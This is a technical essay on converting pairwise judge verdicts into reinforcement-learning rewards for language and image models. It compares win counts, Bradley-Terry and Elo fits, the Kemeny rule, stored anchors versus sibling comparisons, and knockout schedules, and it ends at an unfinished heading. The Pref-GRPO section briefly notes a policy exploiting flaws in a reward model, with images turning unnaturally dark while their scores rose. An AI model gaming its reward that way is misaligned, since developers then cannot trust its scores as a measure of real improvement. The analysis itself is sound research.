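For the four responses with 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, the fitted scores are 0.55, 0.55, −0.55 and −0.55. The gap between the two pairs is $\ln 3\approx 1.10$, so A or B should beat C or D 75% of the time. After GRPO's normalisation, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as for win counts.

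A fit also fails when one response wins every comparison. No finite score predicts a 100% chance of winning, so the fit raises that response's score without limit. If the judge is perfectly consistent, the score gaps between neighbouring responses all become infinite. The four-response example has a finite solution only because D's win over A contradicts the other verdicts.

The usual way to keep the scores finite is regularisation, such as adding a small fraction of a win to each side of every comparison. For four responses in a consistent order, adding half a win gives scores of about 0.86, 0.28, −0.28 and −0.86, while adding a tenth of a win gives 2.17, 0.66, −0.66 and −2.17. After normalisation, the top two advantages are 1.35 and 0.43 in the first case and 1.35 and 0.41 in the second. Win counts give 1.34 and 0.45, so in a small, complete round robin, fitting scores produces almost the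 same advantages as counting wins.

### Elo ratings

Elo ratings, best known from chess, use the same model on a different scale:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_B-E_A)/400}}$$

A gap of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, and the gap of 1.10 in the example above corresponds to 191 points. Developers can calculate Elo ratings in two ways. *The Token Games* (2026) rates language models by having them set puzzles for each other. It fits all the ratings at once to the wins, losses and draws, and fixes one model's rating at 1,000 because only differences between ratings matter.

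The other way is to update the ratings after each comparison, as *SciArena* (2025) describes in its account of online Elo:

$$R_i' = R_i + K\,(S-E)$$

Here $S$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, $E$ is the predicted chance of winning, and $K$ sets the size of the update. This update suits a leaderboard that receives new results every day, but *SciArena* points out that the ratings depend on the order of the comparisons.

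That drawback can be serious when the ratings become rewards. Suppose a group has only A, B and D, each with a starting rating of 1,000, and $K$ is 32. A beats B, then B beats D, then D beats A. Each response has one win and one loss, so a fit would rate them equally and the policy would learn nothing from the group. Online Elo rates them 998.5, 1,000.7 and 1,000.8, which GRPO turns into advantages of −1.41, 0.69 and 0.72. A's large penalty comes entirely from the order in which the judge compared the pairs.

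Fitting is worth the extra work when responses were compared different numbers of times or against opponents of different strength. A response that won two of four comparisons against the best responses in the group is probably better than one that won two of four against the worst, even though their win rates are equal. A fit accounts for the strength of the opponents, as long as a chain of comparisons connects all the responses.

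*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses Elo ratings in this situation. Its judge, RRM, is one of the pairwise judges that Song and colleagues compared with their pointwise judge. To train a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, the paper sampled eight responses per prompt, compared each with four randomly chosen others, and converted the 32 results into Elo ratings. The policy's accuracy on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose steadily during training, although it never saw a reference answer.

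The random schedule is hard to justify at this group size, however, because a complete round robin needs only 28 comparisons, four fewer than the random draw. If each response's four opponents are distinct, the draw covers about 23 of the 28 pairs on average and repeats some of them. A round robin would have covered every pair once, so simple win counts would have been enough.

*Reward Reasoning Model* also compared Elo ratings with a knockout tournament for choosing the best of eight answers to mathematics problems. Elo was more accurate by 0.3 percentage points with a single run per comparison and by 0.1 with eight votes. But this comparison measures only whether a method finds a good winner, while GRPO also uses the rewards of the other seven responses.

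### Cycles and the Kemeny rule

Neither a win count nor a Bradley-Terry fit removes the contradictions in a judge's verdicts, but win counts do reveal how many there are. In any three responses without a cycle, exactly one beats the other two. A response with $w_i$ wins does this in $w_i(w_i-1)/2$ trios, so the number of trios that form a cycle is

$$\binom{N}{3}-\sum_i\frac{w_i(w_i-1)}{2}$$

In the four-response example, this is $4-(1+1+0+0)=2$, the most cycles four responses can have. Eight responses form 56 trios, and a judge that guessed at random would produce 14 cycles on average. A developer could use this formula to monitor the judge's consistency throughout training without extra judge calls.

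The Kemeny rule, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959, resolves cycles by choosing the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts. When there are several votes per pair, each vote counts:

$$\pi^* = \arg\min_\pi \sum_{i \text{ before } j \text{ in } \pi} n_{ji}$$

For the four responses, the Kemeny order is A, B, C, D, which contradicts only D's win over A. If each response's reward is the number of responses ranked below it, the rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table compares these rewards with win counts. Its last two columns use an average over all possible orders.

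| Response | Win count | Advantage | Kemeny reward | Advantage | Average over orders | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.00 | 3 | 1.34 | 2.11 | 1.14 |
| B | 2 | 1.00 | 2 | 0.45 | 1.95 | 0.83 |
| C | 1 | −1.00 | 1 | −0.45 | 1.05 | −0.83 |
| D | 1 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.34 | 0.89 | −1.14 |

Win counts don't record who beat whom, so A gets no extra credit for beating B directly. The Kemeny reward depends only on the final order, so it doesn't show that the judge's comparisons contradicted each other. D gets the lowest reward even though it beat A and won as often as C, and the advantages are the same as if the judge had been consistent.

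Which of these is better depends on how the judge makes mistakes. If it is equally likely to be wrong about every pair, the Kemeny order is the most probable true order. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, mistakes are more common when two responses are close in quality, and the probability of the whole set of verdicts is

$$\frac{e^{\sum_i w_i s_i}}{\prod_{i<j}(e^{s_i}+e^{s_j})}$$

The verdicts enter this formula only through the win counts $w_i$. Once those are known, who beat whom gives no further information about the hidden scores, so separating A from B just adds noise. Judges plausibly do make more mistakes on close pairs, which favours using win counts.

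Even if every verdict is equally reliable, the Kemeny order can suggest more certainty than the verdicts support. Suppose each verdict is right 80% of the time and all 24 orders were equally likely beforehand. The order A, B, C, D is then at least four times as probable as any other, but its probability is only 31%. The table's averages take each response's position in all 24 orders, weighted by the probability of each order. The resulting rewards of 2.11, 1.95, 1.05 and 0.89 are much closer to the win counts than to the Kemeny rewards.

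### The greedy version in *RRC*

Finding the exact Kemeny order becomes very slow for long lists, so *RRC* uses a greedy approximation. It first fixes the order of the pair with the most lopsided vote. It then adds any orderings that follow logically (if A is above B and B is above C, A must be above C) and repeats the process with the next most lopsided pair, discarding any verdict that would create a cycle. If D beat A by 5 votes to 3 and the other five results were 7 to 1, the procedure would fix those five first, discard D's win and return A, B, C, D.

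This method is less reliable with one vote per pair, because every result then has the same margin. If the program goes through the pairs alphabetically, it fixes A over B, A over C and D over A. That puts D above B and C too, so the program discards D's losses to them and returns D, A, B, C. This order contradicts two verdicts and changes D's advantage from −1.34 to +1.34. A group of eight has only 40,320 possible orders, so a program could avoid this problem by checking them all.

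Wang and colleagues tested the adjustment by removing it. AlpacaEval2 scores were higher with the adjustment than without it, by 0.6 points for the 3-billion-parameter judge and 1.9 points for the 8-billion-parameter judge. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a multiple-choice knowledge test, the gains were 1.3 and 1.5 points. Scores were higher with the adjustment in all four comparisons, but the differences are small. A win rate near 40% on AlpacaEval2's 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

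The results are also hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where adding eight votes and the adjustment together raised the AlpacaEval2 score with the larger judge by 1.3 points, from 38.7 to 40.0. If the adjustment alone added 1.9 points in those runs, the extra votes must have lowered the score by 0.6. Random variation between training runs seems a more likely explanation.

It is also unclear what the experiment compared. The equation in *RRC* sets the reward to the number of wins, but its pseudocode sorts the responses and rewards each one by the number ranked below it, even when the adjustment is off. Although A and B each have two wins, the pseudocode would give one of them a reward of three, depending on how the sorting routine orders ties.

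### Win rates in a working system

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested win rates as rewards for an image generator, FLUX.1-dev. The generator produced eight images per prompt, and UnifiedReward-Think, a judge model that can read images, compared every pair. Each image's reward was its win rate, without fitting scores to the comparisons or correcting for cycles.

In a control run, the researchers took scores from UnifiedReward, a pointwise reward model, and converted them to win rates by counting how many images in the group scored lower. This changes the form of the reward but not the model that supplies it. The researchers' own benchmark, UniGenBench, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether images match their prompts, and GenEval is an independent test of the same ability.

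| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| UnifiedReward scores converted to win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge, 10% of verdicts flipped | 67.92 | 70.12 |

The pairwise judge's win rates beat pointwise scores by 5.84 points on UniGenBench and 3.25 on GenEval. Converting the pointwise scores to win rates accounts for only 0.70 and 0.85 of those points, respectively, so most of the improvement came with the change of judge. The two judges differ in format, and the pairwise one also reasons before giving its verdict.

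*Pref-GRPO* nevertheless describes the switch to relative comparisons as the key to stable training, mainly because of how the images changed. When the policy trained on UnifiedReward's scores, its images became unnaturally dark even as their scores rose. Converting the same scores to win rates greatly reduced the darkening in the examples shown.

One possible reason is that win rates limit the influence of outliers. If four images score 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.99, GRPO gives the last one an advantage of 1.70, or 1.34 if the scores are first converted to win rates. An image that gets an exceptional score by exploiting a flaw in the reward model therefore has less effect on training. But the conversion also exaggerates the differences among the other three, whose advantages change from −0.85, −0.57 and −0.28 to −1.34, −0.45 and 0.45.

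The last row of the table shows that training tolerated random errors well. Each win rate combines seven comparisons, so a few flipped verdicts tend to swap neighbouring images without moving the best to the bottom. With 10% of verdicts flipped, the error in an image's win count has a standard deviation of about 0.8, slightly less than the gap between neighbouring ranks. The result doesn't show that training would tolerate a judge whose errors all favour the same kind of image, because such errors don't cancel out.

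Computing rewards from comparisons took 7 seconds per training step, compared with 3 seconds for pointwise scores. With 16 images per prompt, it took 22 seconds, compared with 5 for pointwise scores.

### A policy that judges itself

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used pairwise judging on a much larger scale to train Kimi K2, a language model released in July 2025. For tasks such as creative writing, Kimi K2 ranks its own responses by comparing them in pairs using written criteria. Some criteria are general, and others were written by human annotators for particular kinds of instruction. Moonshot AI first trained the model to judge using preference data. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the judge with results from tasks that have checkable answers, so that the judge would improve along with the policy.

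Moonshot AI describes the comparisons but gives no formula for turning them into rewards. The omission matters more here than it would under GRPO, because Kimi K2's training algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. For each response $y_i$ to a prompt $x$, it minimises

$$\Big(r(x,y_i)-\bar r(x)-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\Big)^2$$

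where $\bar r(x)$ is the mean reward, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the responses, and $\tau$ controls how far the policy moves. The expression is zero when the log of the probability ratio equals $(r-\bar r)/\tau$. In a group of eight, using win counts in place of win rates would make that target seven times as large, unless the developer also increased $\tau$ sevenfold.

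## Should a response be compared with its siblings or with a fixed reference?

In a round robin, a response's reward depends on what else the policy happened to write for the same prompt. The main alternative is to compare every response with a single reference answer or several anchors stored before training began. The choice matters little at first, when the policy still writes much like the model that produced the stored answers, but it matters more as the policy improves.

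### One stored reference

The simplest reward of this kind is +1 if the judge prefers the response to the reference and −1 if it doesn't. If a share $p$ of the group beats the reference, the mean reward is $2p-1$. Every reward squared is 1, so the variance is

$$1-(2p-1)^2=4p(1-p)$$

The variance is 1 when half the responses in the group win and 0.36 when nine in ten win. It is zero when they all win or all lose, so the policy learns nothing from the comparisons in those cases.

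GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which hides this decline until the variance reaches zero. Each winner then has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each loser $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. If seven of eight responses beat the reference, the seven get 0.38 each and the eighth gets −2.65, so a single mistaken verdict can cause a large update.

Groups with identical rewards also become common as the policy becomes much better or worse than the reference. If each of eight responses has a 50% chance of beating the reference, all eight get the same reward less than 1% of the time. With a 90% chance, this happens in 43% of groups, and with a 95% chance, in 66%.

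MiniMax, a Chinese developer, compared each response with a single reference answer when training a reasoning model on tasks without checkable answers, such as creative writing. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the judge returned −1 if the response was worse than the reference, 0 if it was similar and 1 if it was better. To produce the references, MiniMax had several of its own models and outside models answer each prompt. It then evaluated the answers and chose the "most suitable" one by Swiss-system scoring, which pairs answers with similar records in each round and eliminates none. If a prompt set explicit constraints, a program also checked whether the response met them.

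It isn't clear what made a reference suitable. If the reference is the best available answer, a policy that almost never beats it gets almost no signal. Scoring similar answers 0 helps a little, because a group of ties and losses still has some variance. The variance is highest when the policy beats the reference about half the time, and the answer that meets this condition changes during training. *MiniMax-M1* doesn't test the choice of reference separately from the rest of the training.

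### Drawing the reference from the group

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained writing models at Alibaba, mostly on Chinese data. They first considered using a good response from one round of training as the reference for the next. They report that the policy soon surpassed the reference, but give no figures. To solve this, their method, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), takes the reference from the current group of responses.

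For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses and the program picks one at random as $o_{\text{ref}}$. The judge compares it with the others, writing a critique of each pair that ends in two scores between 0 and 10. The reward is

$$R_i=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } S_i>S_{\text{ref}} \text{ in every vote}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $S_i$ and $S_{\text{ref}}$ are the two scores. BRPO uses $R_i$ directly as the advantage, without subtracting a mean or dividing by a standard deviation.

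A randomly chosen reference may be the best or worst response in the group, which makes nearly all the rewards equal. BRPO therefore discards a prompt when $|\sum_i R_i|/16$ exceeds 0.6, keeping only groups with 4 to 12 winners. This can waste a lot of judging. If the judge were perfectly consistent, the reference would be equally likely to hold any of the 16 ranks. The rule would then discard an average of 7 groups in 16 if the reference itself counts as −1, as the formula implies. A noisier judge produces fewer lopsided groups, so fewer are discarded.

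BRPO is closer to a round robin than to MiniMax's method, despite the word "reference". The chance that a response beats a randomly chosen sibling equals its expected win rate against all its siblings. BRPO estimates that win rate from one opponent instead of 15, which takes 15 comparisons per group instead of 120. The rewards are less detailed, though. The reference splits the ranked group into two blocks at a random point, and all responses in a block get the same reward, so two neighbouring responses get different rewards only if the split falls between them.

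Jia and colleagues say that the advantages average zero without normalisation. By symmetry, this is true for a single vote without ties, ignoring the reference itself. But if the judge votes twice and guesses each time, a response wins both votes only a quarter of the time, so the average reward before filtering is −0.5. A constant offset like this doesn't change the expected direction of the update, but it makes the updates noisier.

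BRPO raised the score of Qwen3-32B-Base on 211 writing prompts from 1.23 to 3.84, as measured by a reward model trained for evaluation. A run with a scalar reward model and GRPO reached 2.83, and its responses turned into gibberish. Starting from a model already fine-tuned for writing, BRPO reached 3.93 and the scalar run 3.69. Human evaluators compared those last two models on 166 prompts. They preferred the BRPO model on 28 and the scalar one on 18, and saw no difference on the other 120. If neither model were better, a split at least that uneven would still happen nearly one time in five.

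These experiments change the judge and the reward formula together, so they don't show how much the random reference contributed. A run with the same judge and a stored reference would have tested this directly. However, the judge trained the better policy even though it was less accurate than the scalar model, picking the preferred response in 57.5% of creative-writing pairs compared with the scalar model's 64.7%.

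### Several anchors

The anchor runs in *RRC* replace the single reference with $n$ stored responses, called anchors, and reward each response in proportion to the number of anchors it beats. Wang and colleagues used a fixed reference policy to generate the anchors for every training prompt in advance, which took about an hour on 16 GPUs.

The number of wins divided by $n$ estimates the response's quantile, the probability that it beats a random response from the reference policy. For a response that wins half the time, the standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.18 with 8 anchors, 0.13 with 16 and 0.03 with 256.

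The returns should therefore diminish quickly, and they did. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, 8 or 16 anchors were enough for a substantial gain, while at 256 the scores levelled off or fell slightly. Wang and colleagues suggest that large sets of anchors lack diversity and so add redundant comparisons. Redundancy can explain the levelling off but not the fall, since more samples from the same policy can't make the estimated quantile less accurate. Random variation between training runs is enough to explain a slight fall.

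Using several anchors also delays the point at which the whole group gets the same reward. Suppose each response beats each anchor 95% of the time and the comparisons are independent. With eight anchors, all eight responses win every comparison in only 4% of groups, compared with 66% for a single reference. However, much of the remaining variation is luck. If seven responses win all eight comparisons and the other wins seven, GRPO gives that response an advantage of −2.65 because of one loss.

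The policies in *RRC* probably never got this far ahead of their anchors. With the 8-billion-parameter judge, training against anchors raised the policy's AlpacaEval2 win rate against GPT-4's answers from 27.4% to 39.4%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a policy that improves this much beats its earlier version about 63% of the time. If the reference policy was roughly the starting policy, the anchors were still useful for comparison when training ended. A longer run could replace them during training, as *RankBuffer* does.

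Training took 10.6 hours with anchors and 13.2 hours with siblings, even though anchors require more comparisons. Eight responses and eight anchors need 64 comparisons, while a round robin among eight siblings needs 28. Wang and colleagues attribute the efficiency to preparing the anchors beforehand. It may also help that the judge can compare a response with the anchors as soon as it is finished, without waiting for its siblings, but they don't measure this.

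### Why the training curve stays flat

Developers usually track reinforcement learning by plotting the average reward, which should rise as the policy improves. If the reward is a response's win rate against its siblings, the average stays at one half whether the policy gets much better or collapses into nonsense, because each win for one sibling is a loss for another.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, warn that their reward curve is not a reliable sign of convergence, because the set of responses being compared keeps changing. Their method runs repeated knockout tournaments among eight responses to a research question and gives a point for every match won. Each two-way tournament awards 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 points, whatever the quality of the responses. The method then rescales the points so that the best response gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The average rescaled reward can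 therefore change only when the points are spread differently among the responses.

Developers who use sibling rewards need another way to measure progress. Yang and colleagues used training rewards only to check that the reward computation was working, and judged the policy on a separate benchmark. Wang and colleagues saved the policy every 100 steps, compared each saved version's answers with GPT-4o's on 500 prompts, and kept the version that did best. So a stored reference is useful for measuring progress even if the reward doesn't use it.

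Rewards from anchors rise during training because the anchors stay fixed while the policy improves. They also rise if the policy learns to exploit a weakness of the judge. A rising reward therefore shows that the judge increasingly prefers the policy's responses to the anchors, which is weaker evidence of improvement than a separate evaluation.

### What self-comparison optimises

If the average win rate is stuck at one half, it may seem strange that training on it achieves anything. The explanation is that the algorithm treats the opponent as fixed during each update. At step $t$, it adjusts $\pi$ to increase

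$$J_t(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_t}[P(y\succ y')]$$

where $P(y\succ y')$ is the probability that the judge prefers $y$ to $y'$, and $\pi_t$ is the policy that wrote the current group. Before the update $\pi$ equals $\pi_t$ and $J_t$ is one half. A small enough step in the right direction lifts it above one half, so the new policy beats the old one more often than not. The new policy then becomes the opponent and the win rate returns to one half.

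Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work out where this process leads. For a single prompt, an idealised version of the update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t)}$$

where $P(y\succ\pi_t)$ is the win rate of response $y$ against the current policy and $\eta$ is the step size. Responses with above-average win rates become more likely. The process can settle only at a policy $\pi^*$ against which no response wins more than half the time:

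$$P(y\succ\pi^*)\le\tfrac12\quad\text{for every } y$$

This condition describes an equilibrium of a two-player game. Each player submits a policy, the judge compares a response from each, and a player's payoff is the probability of winning. If both submit $\pi^*$, neither can gain by switching to another policy. Swamy and colleagues call such a policy a minimax winner. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, call it a Nash equilibrium and propose training toward it instead of maximizing a reward model's score.

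An equilibrium always exists, but there may be several. Munos and colleagues prove that a KL penalty leaves exactly one. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalty makes each player's objective strictly curved in that player's own policy, so there can't be two equilibria.

Swamy and colleagues also prove that the average of the policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$ approaches an equilibrium as training continues. The proof covers any update rule that, in the long run, does as well on average as the best fixed policy would have done. But developers normally keep only the latest policy, which may circle the equilibrium without converging to it.

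If the judge's preferences follow a single hidden score, the equilibrium is the response with the highest score. Training against a stored reference leads to the same response, because a higher score always means a higher win rate. The two methods differ in how strong the signal is during training. Suppose that two responses have hidden scores of 4 and 5 and the reference has a score of 0. They beat the reference 98.2% and 99.3% of the time, and with a KL penalty, a difference of about one percentage point may be too small to justify moving the policy. Compared directly, the second response beats the first 73% of the time.

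### Rock, paper, scissors

When preferences form a cycle, comparing responses with a fixed reference and comparing them with their siblings can produce different policies, even after unlimited training. Suppose the policy can give only three responses, rock, paper and scissors, and the judge prefers paper to rock, scissors to paper and rock to scissors. Two copies of the same response each get half a win.

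If the reference policy chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, paper wins 62.5% of comparisons against it, rock 50% and scissors 37.5%, counting a tie as half a win. Without a KL penalty, training against this reference leads to a policy that always chooses paper. That policy does as well as possible against the reference but always loses to scissors.

Self-comparison also favours paper at first, because paper is the best answer to the initial policy. But the opponent changes as the policy does. Once the policy answers paper 60% of the time and the others 20% each, scissors has a win rate of 70% and training begins to favour it. Only a policy that chooses all three equally often leaves no response with an advantage.

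With a KL penalty towards the reference policy $\mu$, one formula covers both methods:

$$\pi(y)\propto\mu(y)\,e^{P(y\,\succ\,\text{opponent})/\beta}$$

The opponent is $\mu$ when comparing with a fixed reference and the trained policy $\pi$ in self-comparison. The table shows results for $\beta=0.05$. Its last column gives the highest win rate of any single response against the policy.

| Policy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best response against it |
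|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 25% | 25% | paper, 63% |
| Trained against the reference | 14% | 85% | 1% | scissors, 86% |
| Trained against itself | 34% | 35% | 31% | paper, 51% |

Training against the reference produces a policy that is easier to beat than the reference was. (The formula leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would change the exact percentages.)

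Cycles like this can arise even if every individual is consistent. In an example adapted from Munos and colleagues, three kinds of people judge answers A, B and C. The first kind (30%) prefers B to A, the second (35%) prefers A to C, and the third (35%) prefers C to B. Each is indifferent within the other two pairs. Overall, B beats A 65% of the time, C beats B 67.5% of the time, and A beats C 67.5% of the time.

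A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on these preferences scores A slightly above the others, so a policy that maximises the score always answers A. Training against a stored reference that gives the three answers equally often has the same result, because A wins 50.8% of comparisons against it. The equilibrium gives A and B 35% of the time each and C 30%. If the first kind of person became slightly more common than the other two, the reward model's highest-scoring answer would change from A to B, while the equilibrium would barely change.

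Swamy and colleagues tested a similar case with three populations and three options. Self-comparison found the equilibrium almost exactly for a range of population sizes, while training with a reward model typically ended with a single option, far from the equilibrium. They kept updating the reward model during training, so old data did not cause this result. Their other experiments used simulated robots, and they left language models for later work.

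They also flipped some of the verdicts at random, and self-comparison then did about as well as a reward model on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages out errors over all the comparisons it was trained on, while a win rate averages them only over the current opponents. A language-model judge that applies the same criteria to every pair may produce few real cycles, in which case the noise could matter more than the difference between equilibrium and best response.

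### Does a moving opponent disturb training?

Wang and colleagues argue that anchors should come from a fixed policy because opponents drawn from the current policy add an unwanted term to the gradient. Let $o$ be a response and $a$ its opponent, both written by the policy $\pi_\theta$. Differentiating the expected reward gives two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[o\succ a]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[o\succ a]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)\big]$$

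The first improves the responses. The second, which *RRC* calls baseline drift, arises because the opponent depends on the same parameters. According to the proof, this drift makes training less stable, and a fixed reference policy removes it.

The formula is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Swapping the names $o$ and $a$ in the second term, and assuming no ties, turns it into

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\mathbf{1}[o\succ a])\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o)\big]=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[o\succ a]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o)\big]$$

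because the expected value of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o)$ is zero. The second term therefore cancels the first exactly. It has to, since the expected reward is always one half and a constant has no gradient. An algorithm that included the drift term would never move the policy at all.

GRPO computes the rewards first and treats them as constants, so only the first term enters the update. That term is the gradient of $J_t$, the win rate against the current policy with the opponent held fixed.

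The remaining part of the argument, that the target moves from one update to the next, is correct. As the policy improves, the same response earns a lower reward because it is compared with stronger siblings, so guarantees for a fixed objective don't apply. *RRC* claims that the moving target also increases the variance of the gradient, but the proof doesn't derive this.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so a general fall in rewards matters only if it changes how responses compare with one another. When preferences follow a hidden score, a new opponent never changes the order of the responses. For example, responses with scores of 1 and 0 win 73% and 50% of the time against an opponent with a score of 0, and 27% and 12% against one with a score of 2. The gap shrinks from 23 to 15 percentage points, but the first response stays ahead. A new opponent can reverse the order only when preferences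 are cyclic, as when scissors overtakes paper in the game above.

### Old and new opponents in practice

The results in *RRC* lean towards anchors. Wang and colleagues compared anchors with siblings in six settings, with different policies and judges, and tested each policy on five benchmarks. Without repeated votes, anchors scored higher in 25 of the 30 results, by about one point on average. These results come from only six pairs of training runs, so they aren't fully independent. The anchor runs also used more than twice as many judge comparisons per group. And the trained policies were probably still close to the one that wrote the anchors, so these runs are weak evidence of what happens later in training.

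Munos and colleagues report an experiment in which the policy moved much further. They trained models to summarise text, using a learned preference model to compare the policy's summary with an opponent's. In one run, the opponent was always the starting policy. In another, it was the current policy. Further runs used a mixture of the two, in which each response's probability was proportional to

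$$\pi(y)^{1-\beta}\,\mu(y)^{\beta}$$

with $\mu$ as the starting policy and $\beta$ as its weight in the mixture. A larger model, PaLM 2 Large, then compared the trained models with one another. Each row of the table gives one model's win rates in percent.

| Opponent during training | against the starting policy | against the model in row 1 | against the model in row 2 | against the model in row 3 |
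|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Starting policy | 94.3 | – | 21.1 | 16.3 |
| 2. Current policy | 98.3 | 78.9 | – | 40.8 |
| 3. Mixture, $\beta=0.125$ | 98.2 | 83.7 | 59.2 | – |

The model trained to beat the starting policy beat it less often than the model trained against itself did. This is consistent with a weakness of fixed references. Once the policy beats the reference nearly every time, better summaries earn almost no extra reward, and the KL penalty discourages further change. At a win rate of 94.3%, all eight responses in a group would beat a single reference about 63% of the time.

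Munos and colleagues didn't tune each method separately, and they present the results as an illustration, not as proof that one method is best. The gap between the first two rows is still large, but the advantage of the mixture is less certain. The model trained with $\beta=0.125$ beat all 13 others in the comparison, but the models trained with $\beta$ at 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5 had win rates of 50.4%, 54.5% and 49.9% against the self-trained model. This irregular pattern may be due as much to variation between runs as to the choice of opponent.

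## How can a ranking be obtained with fewer judge calls?

Comparing a policy's responses with each other requires no stored opponents, but the number of comparisons in a round robin grows with the square of the group size. The table shows what a round robin and its main alternatives need for a group of $N$ responses. Comparisons within a step can run in parallel, but each step must wait for the previous one.

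| Schedule | Comparisons | $N=8$ | $N=16$ | Steps for $N=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | $N(N-1)/2$ | 28 | 120 | 1 |
| Eight stored anchors | $8N$ | 64 | 128 | 1 |
| Three knockout tournaments | $3(N-1)$ | 21 | 45 | 3 |
| Seeded elimination | $2(N-1)$ | 14 | 30 | 4 |
| Ring of neighbours | $N$ | 8 | 16 | 1 |
| *RankBuffer* | $N$ insertions, up to $N/2$ local rankings | 8 to 12 | 16 to 24 | 2 |

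In *ArenaRL*, Zhang and colleagues judge each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judge calls. Their seeded elimination therefore takes 28 calls for eight responses, as many as a round robin that judges each pair once.

Comparing responses with stored anchors saves no judge calls at this group size. In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues present anchors as the more efficient option and give the complexity of a round robin among $m$ responses as $O(m\log m)$. In the same passage they call it quadratic, which is correct because a round robin takes $m(m-1)/2$ calls. Comparing $m$ responses with $n$ anchors takes $mn$ calls, which is fewer than a round robin only if $n<(m-1)/2$. Their main experiments use eight anchors, which save calls only in groups of 18 or more responses.

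Sorting $m$ responses takes on the order of $m\log m$ judge calls. Eight responses have 40,320 possible orders, and an A-or-B verdict can at best halve the number still possible, so no schedule can guarantee the full order in fewer than 16 verdicts. Merge sort never needs more than 17. If the judge were perfectly consistent, a program could predict the other 11 of a round robin's 28 verdicts. With a noisy judge, those extra verdicts help to average out mistakes. A schedule with fewer calls than a round robin therefore gives up some of the order, some of the averaging, or both.

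### Knockout brackets

Zhang and colleagues used the round robin as their standard and tested four cheaper schedules against it.

- Anchor-based ranking. The policy writes one of the eight responses by greedy decoding and samples the other seven with more randomness. The judge compares each sampled response with the greedy one and scores both. Each sampled response keeps the score from its only match, the greedy response gets the average of its seven scores, and these eight scores set the order.
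- Swiss system. After three rounds between responses with equal records, the ranking depends on wins and on how many wins a response's opponents had.
- Double elimination. A response goes out after its second defeat. The initial pairings are random.
- Seeded single elimination. The anchor-based ranking supplies the seeds for a knockout tournament, which pairs the top seed with the bottom one. The further a response gets, the higher it ranks. Average scores from earlier matches separate responses that go out in the same round.

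Anchor-based ranking takes only seven comparisons, but it never compares two sampled responses directly. Their order depends on scores from separate judge calls, and the judge may be stricter in one call than in the other. The knockout stage adds seven direct comparisons, most of them between responses that the seeding alone could not rank reliably.

The seeding matters because a knockout tournament with a random draw can rank good responses too low. If the judge is perfectly consistent, the best of eight responses always wins. The second-best response meets it in the first round one time in seven and in the semi-final two times in seven, so it reaches the final only four times in seven. A first-round loss puts the second-best response in the bottom half of the ranking, where advantages are negative, so training discourages it. Accurate seeding avoids this by keeping the strongest responses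 apart until late in the tournament.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with each schedule and tested it on Open-Travel, their set of 250 travel-planning requests. Two evaluator models compared Qwen3-8B's plans with stored baseline plans. Before reinforcement learning, the policy's mean win rate was 16.4%.

| Schedule | Comparisons per group of eight | Mean win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor-based ranking | 7 | 27.8 |
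| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3 |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2 |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5 |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9 |

Seeded elimination used half as many comparisons as the round robin and came within 0.4 points of its win rate. But a win rate near 32% on 250 requests has a standard error of about 3 points, so the table doesn't establish that the two are equally good. The order of the schedules that use fewer comparisons is also uncertain, because the 4.7-point gap between anchor-based ranking and seeded elimination is only slightly larger than the standard error of the difference between two such win rates.

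The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of seeding. Double elimination used a random draw because seeding it would have taken more comparisons. There was no single-elimination run with a random draw. Seeded single elimination may have done better than double elimination because of its seeding, its bracket or chance.

A stronger argument for schedules with fewer comparisons is that, for the same amount of judging, ranking more responses roughly may be better than ranking fewer precisely. With seeded elimination, the win rate was 20.8% with two responses per prompt, 32.5% with eight and 41.8% with 16. A seeded bracket of 16 takes 30 comparisons, about as many as the round robin of eight that reached 32.9%. However, the policy has to write twice as many travel plans for the larger group and call its tools for each one.

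### Repeating the draw

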